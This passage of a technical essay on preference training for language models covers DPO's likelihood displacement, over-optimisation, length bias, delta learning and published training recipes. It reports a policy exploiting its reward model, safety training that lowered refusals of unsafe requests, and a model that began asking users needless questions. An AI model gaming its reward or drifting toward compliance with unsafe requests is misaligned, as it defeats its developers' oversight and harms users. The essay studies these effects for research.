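Tülu 2 then showed that DPO also worked at 70 billion parameters. Interconnects rated that model about level with the original ChatGPT on average. However, UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so models trained on the dataset had already seen test questions. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Tülu 2, released a cleaned version. UltraFeedback still came first in Ivison and colleagues' later comparison of 14 datasets.

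### How a chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose training continues on the pair from the earlier worked example, again with $\beta=0.1$:

| | Reference model | Policy, earlier | Policy, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −100 | −98 | −103 |
| Rejected response | −95 | −101 | −111 |
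| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.241 |

The later policy has the lowest loss, but the chosen response is only a twentieth as likely as it was at the start. Its log-probability fell by 3, while that of the rejected response fell by 16, and the loss decreases as the gap between them widens. Lambert shows the same pattern in a real DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the chosen responses could lose probability while the margin widened.

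The lost probability has to go to other responses. If it goes to a paraphrase of the chosen one, this does no harm. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement. Their paper, *Unintentional Unalignment*, shows that the probability can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt that asked for a one-token answer agreeing or disagreeing. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

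The explanation lies in the vectors a model uses to represent tokens, which tend to be similar for tokens with related meanings. Razin and colleagues prove that, among the tokens outside the pair, a DPO update most favours those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is +1, so the update favours positive tokens such as "Yes". The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two answers share, which the developer wanted to keep.

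For longer responses, they derived a similarity score that a developer can compute before training. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors as it reads the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-H_c\cdot H_c,$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two responses more alike. They tested it by training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, and at the lowest scores they gained some. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

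### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two fairly safe models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified refusals. Refusals ranked above compliant responses, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, as in "No" over "Never".

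DPO cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Each model had written its own preference pairs, which usually helps but isn't enough on its own to prevent displacement.

Better data prevented the drop in refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates above where they had started. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding to the loss an SFT term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

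Most DPO runs aren't this harmful. The method has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that the probability usually moves to acceptable responses. Safety data are riskier because a small change in meaning separates a refusal from compliance. Lambert lists two newer remedies, Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, which change the optimisation and the shape of the reward, but says the practical effect of displacement is still not well known.

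### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can also over-optimise its implicit reward. Past some point, the policy continues to fit the preference pairs better while its own responses get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found consistent trends of this kind in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC (another loss for preference pairs).

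Knowing when to stop training is difficult. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that the loss on held-out pairs is only loosely related to the quality of what the model writes. After one pass through the data, Zephyr ranked its training pairs almost perfectly, a classic sign of overfitting, yet two more passes improved its benchmark scores. A developer therefore has to save checkpoints and evaluate the responses each one generates.

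Many proposed corrections require the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. Public datasets rarely make this possible to obtain. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from proprietary models such as GPT-4, and outsiders can't look up the probabilities of those responses.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, avoids the problem by training several small add-on modules for the same model, each on a separate part of the data. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the resulting versions assigns to it, and rescales. Suppose three versions give these probabilities, and ignore a correction that PEPO makes for each version:

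| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Response B | 75% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

PEPO makes A four times as likely as B, whereas an average would favour B because of a single version that may have learned a quirk of its share of the data. To generate text, PEPO draws a response from one version. The chance of accepting it is the lowest probability any version gives that response, divided by the probability from the version that wrote it. If version 1 writes B, PEPO keeps it 7% of the time.

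In a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, PEPO provably can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, whereas Song and colleagues' bound for DPO required the data to cover every policy. PEPO also beat DPO in tests on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, it needs more computation when people use it, because it runs several versions of the model for every answer and discards many drafts when the versions disagree.

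### Longer answers

DPO adds up log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, so length affects how easily it can widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1 to the total for a 100-token response and 10 for a 1,000-token response. If the chosen responses are usually longer, the policy can reduce its loss by favouring length. However, according to Interconnects, Eric Mitchell reported results in December 2023 in which DPO-style methods made responses shorter, the opposite of what people had expected.

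A common remedy divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. This removes the arithmetic advantage of longer responses, but the policy can still learn to favour long answers if graders preferred them in the data.

Automatic judges also tend to favour longer responses, which makes new methods hard to assess. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third response to the loss, which the reference model would generate by always picking its most likely next token. If the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the loss also lowers the probability of this third response. In the worked example, the penalty would apply at the start, when the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are −100 and −95, and switch off by the time they reach −98 and −101.

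On Llama 3 8B, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 39.5% to 47.6%, but responses also became 8% longer. Adjusting for length reduces the gain from 8.1 points to 4.5. On Gemma 2 9B, the adjusted gain was 11.3 points. Sun chose the best of several settings by their scores on this same benchmark and used no other benchmarks, so the true gains may be smaller. A default answer can also be good, and Sun doesn't settle how to tell when one should be penalised.

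### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, called the delta, matters more than the quality of the chosen response. If so, DPO can improve a model using pairs in which both responses are worse than what the model could already write. Developers had long assumed that the chosen responses had to be better.

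One study removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 57.8 over eight tests before training on the remaining data, 54.0 after SFT on the chosen responses, and 59.0 after DPO on the preference pairs. The stronger Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT, and 64.5 after DPO.

A deliberately silly experiment isolates the effect by counting responses with more bold section headings as better. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 sections with such headings per response.

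| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples, whereas DPO kept pushing it to use more headings until nearly every word was a heading. Because DPO pushes a model in a direction rather than towards a fixed target, it can take the model beyond its data, but it can also overshoot.

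Geng and colleagues next tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, Tülu 2's successor. Its developers had collected responses from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. The replacement used the same prompts, took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and had no judge. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. These are averages over 11 tests:

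| Model or training data | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| With DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| With DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| With DPO, original Tülu 3 preferences | 63.0 |
| With DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

The smaller model sometimes wrote the better response, but the size rule matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average, 62.9.

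To find out how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses should be, the group built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The gain was smaller when the chosen responses were much worse than the trained model's own. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it had been after SFT. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during those runs, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected responses that were better than anything the model could write.

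They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws one dividing line. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a worse teacher. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a classifier's weights point in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. With $\alpha_0$ for the student and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the better and worse teachers, the student can improve if

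$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,n>0,$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. A student that is right 80% of the time has $\alpha_0=0.81$, and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time have 0.59 and 0.31. The useful part is then about 0.10. With many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so $n$ is usually close to zero. In this example, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

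### When the difference is mostly style

Two language models differ in much more than quality, and their habits aren't random errors that cancel out. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what this does to a dataset with one fixed pair of authors. If the larger model has some habit in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$, then looking only at that habit identifies the chosen response with accuracy

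$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, counting bullet points gives the right label 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't lower that accuracy. In a dataset where many authors write the responses and a judge labels them, responses with bullet points win some comparisons and lose others, so bullet points predict the label less well.

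In one experiment, researchers kept the prompts from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and created new versions in which a single pair of models wrote all the responses. Training on the original data, which used many models and a judge, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score over four tests by 4.80 points. Training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. With single-pair data, the policy ranked its training pairs correctly about 27% more often but did not become more useful, which would be expected if it had learned to recognise which model wrote each response.

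Length partly revealed which model wrote a response. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one 55% of the time, compared with 82% for Qwen3 4B over 0.6B and 87% for Gemma 2 27B over 9B. But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and still gave poor results. On answers to grade-school maths problems, a simple classifier using only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, could also tell the two models apart almost perfectly for one pair and fairly well for another.

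Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and ranked them by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2 1.5B. It made no difference for Mistral 7B, and the results stayed well below those from the original data. Drawing responses from more models therefore only partly fixes the problem. The evidence that style caused the failure is also indirect, because the researchers didn't remove the stylistic differences and retrain.

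These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter model on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B preferred over responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and matched the performance of the OLMo 2 preference data. Curci and colleagues tested five pairs of response-writing models, but not that one. Delta learning can work, but a developer can't assume that every pair of models of different sizes will work.

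### How Olmo 3 changed its preference data

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in its Olmo 3 models, which it trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. SFT had stopped helping the Think models, which reason at length before answering, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made the model worse. The team used those same responses as the chosen ones and paired them with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, aiming for the widest possible gap in quality. Having a judge compare responses from many models was less practical because few open models published their reasoning.

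The final dataset drew on 200,000 prompts. DPO improved the 7-billion-parameter model on most tests but not all:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, conversation | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH, competition maths | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 |

Curci and colleagues later included this pair of Qwen3 models among those that did badly on average. Olmo 3's preference pairs contained long reasoning, where a 32-billion-parameter model's advantage over a tiny one may outweigh differences in style.

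The team trained the Instruct models, which answer directly, on both size-based pairs and pairs ranked by a judge, and the two kinds of data helped in different ways. According to *Research in the Wild*, a set of slides about the project (Geng and Lambert, 2026), the team built the judged pairs by including weak models among those writing the responses and using the worst response as the rejected one, whereas Zephyr had picked the rejected response at random. Using only strong models would have produced small differences between the chosen and rejected responses, which Geng and colleagues had found to be of little use or even harmful.

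Training had several side effects that benchmark scores didn't show. The model sometimes said its name was ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, because it had learned from other models' text and a response that begins by naming its author can still be the better of two. For the Think data, the team removed chosen responses that mentioned another model's identity but kept rejected ones that did, reasoning that a bad response can still provide a useful contrast. The model also did better on hallucination tests while seeming to hallucinate more in ordinary use. Geng and Lambert attribute this to length bias, since a longer answer has more room for invented details.

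The developers also found that training on more pairs could hurt, so they tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. Before choosing a model, they read each candidate's answers to a set of informal questions. Although DPO's loss is simple, Geng and Lambert show a large-scale training run that went wrong until the team changed how the GPUs communicated, how the software divided the model among them, and details of the forward pass.

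A further problem was that an SFT model with lower scores than another could end up far ahead of it after DPO. Zephyr's experiments suggest one reason, since longer DPO training made the model worse if it had already had more than one pass of SFT. A model that has fitted its SFT data very closely may score well before DPO but have less to gain from preferences. SFT may also have already taught one model most of what the preference pairs contain. A team that picks the best SFT model before starting DPO may therefore discard the one that would have been best afterwards. To avoid this, it has to run DPO on several candidates and compare the results, which would mean 20 runs for five SFT models and four DPO settings.

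## Which methods do developers use in the models they release?

Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO in 2023 and switched to DPO for Llama 3 a year later. Many open developers also chose DPO. Since late 2025, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Reflection have described training models on preferences with online reinforcement learning again, using the kind of system they also needed for reasoning and agent tasks. Several smaller open models still have a DPO stage.

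Technical reports are good evidence of what a developer did but weaker evidence of what works best. They rarely include a controlled comparison, and a team may favour a method because it already knows how to run it.

### Meta's change from PPO to DPO

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues collected about 1.4 million human comparisons and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For most of the project they used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that response as in SFT. Only the fifth and last version added PPO, starting from the model produced by rejection sampling. One PPO step on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted roughly 18 to 37 hours.

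Meta already knew how to run PPO when it began work on Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues explain that they wanted a simple procedure because reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. They also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions on IFEval. They gave no scores for this comparison, so outsiders can't tell how well they tuned PPO. The saving in compute is easier to believe, because at 16 bytes per trained parameter, a critic as large as the policy would have added about 6.5 TB of memory, or 81 GPUs of 80 GB each.

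DPO was one step in a much longer process, which Meta repeated six times:

1. Annotators compared responses from recent versions of the model and recorded how strong each preference was. They could also edit the better response to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
3. The latest model generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best.
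4. Meta ran SFT on these responses and other synthetic data.
5. It ran DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs.
6. It averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

To train Llama 3, Meta thus needed labellers, a reward model and a fast way to generate responses, all of which a PPO team also needs. It didn't need a critic or have to keep sending new weights to a running inference server. Collecting new pairs in every round also kept the data close to the current model's outputs, so the process resembled iterative DPO more than a single run on a public dataset.

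Meta had to change the loss too. Some formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a turn, appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so DPO pushed their probability up and down at once. The model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly, and leaving those tokens out of the loss fixed this. Meta also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, which stopped the chosen responses from losing probability. Its learning rate was $10^{-5}$, 20 times Zephyr's, so the low rates that worked for small open models don't apply to every model.

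Lambert lists Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B as another large model of the period that used DPO or a variant. Both cases suggest that groups able to manage PPO also used DPO.

### Tülu 3 tests both

The Allen Institute for AI published more of its reasoning in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which compared several algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7. The best PPO run scored 55.5, standard DPO 55.2 and the better of two SimPO runs 52.9. Length-normalised DPO scored from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on its settings, so the choice of settings mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

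A later comparison used the project's own preference data. PPO and DPO reached similar average scores, but PPO took about 28 hours on two servers and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in server time. The researchers acknowledged that more tuning might have improved PPO. They chose length-normalised DPO because it needed less server time, and kept PPO for training with verifiable rewards in maths and instruction following.

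The final preference data included some of the SFT model's own responses. DPO on these data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by about four points. The reinforcement learning that followed added 0.4 points, although it targeted only a few skills.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order of stages for the institute's next models. The team tried five DPO learning rates between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and the best one differed between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. After general training with DPO, the team used reinforcement learning to improve particular skills. The 13-billion-parameter model went through three rounds, first on a mixture of tasks, then on GSM8K, then on MATH.

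### Where DPO survived in 2025

When developers began training models to reason at length, most of them dropped preference training. *Olmo 3* notes that earlier work had used it mainly to match human values, so developers who wanted better reasoning saw little use for it. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, released in July 2025, was an exception. Its developers used anchored preference optimisation, a DPO variant that gives more control over whether the chosen response gains probability. They then merged the trained model with an earlier checkpoint to recover some of its ability to handle long texts, and did no online reinforcement learning.

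Olmo 3 used DPO for the same purpose, with pairs built from a strong and a weak model, but followed it with reinforcement learning. That makes it possible to see what each stage contributed to the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
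| LiveCodeBench, programming | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, conversation | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| *Average of all 17 published results* | *62.2* | *64.3* | *67.1* |

DPO added 2.2 points to the average and reinforcement learning another 2.8. More than half of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the two automatically checked instruction-following tests. DPO had made the model slightly worse on both. On conversation, which is closest to the original purpose of RLHF, DPO added 6.7 points and reinforcement learning only 1.5.

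The last stage also used a language model to grade responses that no program could check. Its roughly 100,000 prompts covered maths, coding, instruction following and general chat. Olmo 3 therefore trained on something like preferences twice, first offline and then online. The team later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and stopped because it ran out of compute while scores were still rising.

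Liquid AI used length-normalised DPO to train LFM2, a family of small models meant to run on phones and laptops. Lambert describes the DPO data as semi-online. He says training ended with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but Liquid AI's own summary lists model merging as the last stage.

Nvidia has used both online RLHF and offline preference optimisation within its Nemotron 3 family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on the first model, describes online RLHF. Lambert puts Nemotron 3 in the offline group, describing a single stage that combines DPO with binary classifier optimisation, which trains the policy to recognise individual responses as good or bad. That recipe matches a later model, released in April 2026, that also accepts images, video and audio. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), Nvidia used the recipe on image tasks and then ran four stages of reinforcement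 learning.

### How verifiable rewards changed the cost

In 2023, developers' only reason to build an online reinforcement learning system was to train on preferences, so all the work of building one counted against PPO. Reasoning models later became another reason, because training with verifiable rewards requires the same rollouts and weight transfers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the training software behind the Olmo models, treats this infrastructure as a separate engineering problem from the trainer itself. A developer who has solved it can also train on preferences by replacing the answer checker with a model that judges responses.

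Lambert predicted this in an earlier version of his chapter on DPO. He expected investment in reasoning models to bring reinforcement learning back to preference training and make the infrastructure more robust.

Nemotron 3 Nano shows how RLHF can reuse the system built for training with verifiable rewards. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. After SFT, Nvidia trained it with verifiable rewards, then with RLHF, then with verifiable rewards again. Both kinds of training used GRPO, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. In the stages Nvidia calls verifiable, a language model still graded some tasks, such as following subtle instructions over a long conversation. Nvidia therefore already had a system for grading one model's rollouts with another when it began RLHF.

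The reward model still added substantial work. Nvidia used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about two responses before scoring them. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first response is far better. If both responses score 4 but the ranking is 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5, so the preference counts even when the helpfulness scores are tied.

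Comparing every pair among 16 responses would take 120 judgements per prompt. Nvidia instead compared each response with the next and the last with the first, which takes 16. This reduces the judgements per training step from 15,360 to 2,048. A model almost eight times the size of the policy makes each judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which uses the same base model for its reward model, went back to comparing every pair to get a better signal.

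Nvidia also found that responses grew quickly during RLHF. Most of the growth was in the hidden reasoning, even though the reward model received only the final answer. To counter this, the system compares reasoning lengths within each group of responses and adjusts the rewards. If three responses used 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, their rewards would change by +0.25, 0 and −0.25. The shortest response also gets a bonus, but only if its quality is in roughly the top fifth of its group. Nvidia says this cut verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

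NVIDIA has released its post-training software under an open licence, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), so other developers can start from a working system. Some developers' own systems are still incomplete. The Olmo-core team, for example, can export a mixture-of-experts model to an inference engine for evaluation, but hasn't tested whether the transfer is fast enough to repeat throughout a reinforcement learning run. DPO would need only the team's existing trainer.

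### Judges in place of reward models

DeepSeek has gone further than Nvidia by removing the separate reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes having the policy itself judge responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. DeepSeek trained the policy's judging with reinforcement learning alongside its writing, and says this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. This leaves one less large model to train and run, but the policy may overlook the same mistakes when it judges as when it writes.

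DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different subjects in this way and then merged them through on-policy distillation. The final model, $\pi_\theta$, generates responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ would have given to each token, by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight given to specialist $i$. More than ten specialists took part. This stage replaced a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but the final model still has to generate fresh responses, so it uses the rollout system yet again.

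Reflection merged Beam's two specialists by on-policy distillation too. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes three versions of the preference training recipe. The first improved early and then collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. The second stopped improving. The third kept improving after Reflection switched to stronger judges and better comparison responses and corrected the exploits it found.

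Small changes to the judge's output format mattered. When Reflection had the judge score responses one at a time, the scores for each group fell within about a quarter of the available range, which left GRPO little to learn from. When it used the judge's raw probabilities, the rewards were close to the maximum even if two responses barely differed in quality. Reflection settled on pairwise comparisons in which the judge chose one of five levels, and subtracted a length penalty because the judge favoured long answers.

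Training on other tasks could make the model worse at conversation. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks rewarded the model for asking a simulated user for missing information, and it began to ask needless questions in ordinary chat. Reflection added two graders to the preference reward, one to penalise padding such as unnecessary questions and another to penalise withholding an answer. The model then asked needless questions less often. To address this with offline DPO, the team would have had to find or create preference pairs that showed the unwanted behaviour.

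Reflection still used human raters for the final evaluation, and they preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, a larger open model, 56.3% of the time. Reflection's automated judge had predicted 56.5%. This is good evidence that the judge was accurate for that comparison, although Reflection had repeatedly adjusted it to agree with its own raters. Each round of Reflection's human ratings covered only a few hundred prompts, with five people rating each pair, whereas Meta had collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. A developer can therefore start online preference training with far fewer labels of its own, although Reflection's smaller figure excludes the preference data that other companies used to train the models now serving as judges.

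### What closed laboratories leave out

The developers of the strongest models disclose much less. OpenAI confirmed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used RLHF, but withheld the details of its training method, data and compute. Google lists SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as stages in its *Gemini 2.5* report (2025), and says it increased the compute for reinforcement learning and used both verifiable rewards and generative reward models. It doesn't give the loss function or the amount of preference data, or compare its method with DPO. Anthropic published detailed research on RLHF in 2022, but not a full recipe for its recent models.

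OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models with DPO since December 2024. This shows that the company considers DPO useful for adapting a finished model to a customer's preferences, but it doesn't show how the company trains the models it releases.

### Is DPO a path to a solid model but not the best one?

In his 2026 lecture on DPO, Lambert says the method rarely comes up at the frontier, despite being simple and having worked in many models, because most laboratories have the engineers to use methods with higher peak performance. He concludes that DPO is "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best ...". He thinks it works especially well in recipes like Olmo 3's, where training data from many teacher models leave the policy uneven, and that it may help less in cleaner recipes.

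The published recipes can be set against this view:

| Model | Date | Preference method | Source of responses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Online in the PPO stage | Release |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO | New pairs in each of six rounds | Weight averaging |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Length-normalised DPO | Offline, partly its own responses | Verifiable rewards |
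| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | Anchored DPO variant | Offline | Merging |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO | Semi-online | Merging or verifiable rewards (accounts differ) |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | DPO | Offline | Verifiable and judged rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | GRPO with a generative reward model | Online | More verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | DPO with a classifier loss, on image tasks | Offline | Four reinforcement learning stages |
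| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | GRPO with the policy as judge | Online | On-policy distillation |
| Beam | 2026 | GRPO with a generative reward model | Online | On-policy distillation |

The pattern since 2025 fits his assessment. The two largest recent models, DeepSeek-V4 (up to 1.6 trillion parameters) and Beam (501 billion), both use online preference training. The models that rely on offline or semi-online preference training have at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and most of them add reinforcement learning afterwards.

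Llama 3 is the clearest exception. It was among the strongest open models of its time, and Meta reported that DPO had beaten PPO. Meta made that comparison with 2024 tools, before reasoning training became standard, so the result may not hold for a company that now has a mature online system. Nemotron 3 Nano is a different kind of exception, because it is a small model trained online. Its developer already had the system in place, which explains the choice better than the model's size does.

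Lambert's rough figure of "~80% or more" of final performance is hard to test. The Olmo 3 model had 96% of its final average score after DPO, but it already had 93% after SFT, so a percentage of the final score is a poor measure of DPO's contribution. DPO supplied 44% of the total improvement over SFT. This share doesn't show what online preference training would have achieved in place of DPO, because much of the gain after DPO came from tasks with checkable answers.

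Large developers also have other advantages, including data, that make the comparison harder. DeepSeek's account of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released in September 2026, suggests how much data can matter. The company kept its existing training methods and worked almost entirely on producing better tasks and environments for the model to learn from, and it credits that work with essentially all of the improvement from post-training.

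## Does doing RLHF well still take a large engineering team?

A small group can now run online preference training on a model of a few billion parameters without building its own training system. Competing to build the best model still takes many people, but much of their work is buying data, testing models and coordinating training stages, which DPO also requires.

### Buying and checking human comparisons

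Companies that want fresh human preferences often buy them from a data vendor. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000, which he counts as a small one. It runs roughly like this:

1. The buyer finds a vendor with spare capacity. Labellers are scarce, and vendors favour large budgets and well-known customers. Buyers have to book maths and coding work weeks ahead.
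2. The two sides agree on terms and on detailed instructions for the labellers. The default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data.
3. Labellers compare responses from the buyer's current model, and the vendor delivers the results every week.
4. The buyer trains on each batch, evaluates the result and tells the vendor what to change. It usually throws away more of the early batches than of the later ones.
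5. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

All the training and evaluation software has to work before the first batch of data arrives. If it doesn't, the buyer can't tell the vendor what to fix, and the contract may run out while labellers are still comparing responses from a model that nobody trusts. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data they never use in a final model, and that few organisations have enough skilled people to use such data fully.

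Open groups mostly stay out of this market. Lambert's blog post on *Tülu 3* puts the necessary data budgets at $100,000 to $1 million, more than they could afford. In the Castricato interview with Interconnects, he said open projects typically trained on 50,000 to 100,000 examples, and guessed that closed models such as Gemini used around 10 million.

Switching from PPO to DPO doesn't remove any of these steps. Lambert advises teams to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are training or a closely related one, whichever loss they use. Groups save money by replacing human labellers, often with AI feedback or a reward model trained by someone else. GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, a fiftieth of the cost of Lambert's small contract.

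Someone still has to check the data, no matter who supplies the labels. Labellers may favour a response because of how it begins, how long it is or how much it flatters them. Length and formatting are fairly easy to measure and correct, but flattery is harder because the written instructions rarely cover it.

### Maintaining the reward model and the tests

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Someone therefore has to sample new responses, get people to rate some of them, compare the ratings with the scores, and retrain or adjust the reward model when the two diverge.

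Using people to check a model's judges can be a small job. If five people rated one pair for each prompt, each of Reflection's regular checks on Beam's judges took 1,000 to 1,500 judgements, which a few labellers could manage.

Finding the cause of a fault is harder, because a team can't simply look up which preference comparisons led to an unwanted behaviour. Castricato told Interconnects that he had trained several models on the same preference dataset, each with a different random 10% removed. The models behaved differently, but he found the differences very hard to measure and had almost no way to tell which missing examples had caused them.

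Benchmarks miss some of these habits and can also miss improvements. In the same interview, Lambert recalled adding No Robots, a set of professionally written examples, to models at Hugging Face. The developers considered it their most valuable data, yet it didn't raise any benchmark scores. A team without people who read the model's answers might have dropped it.
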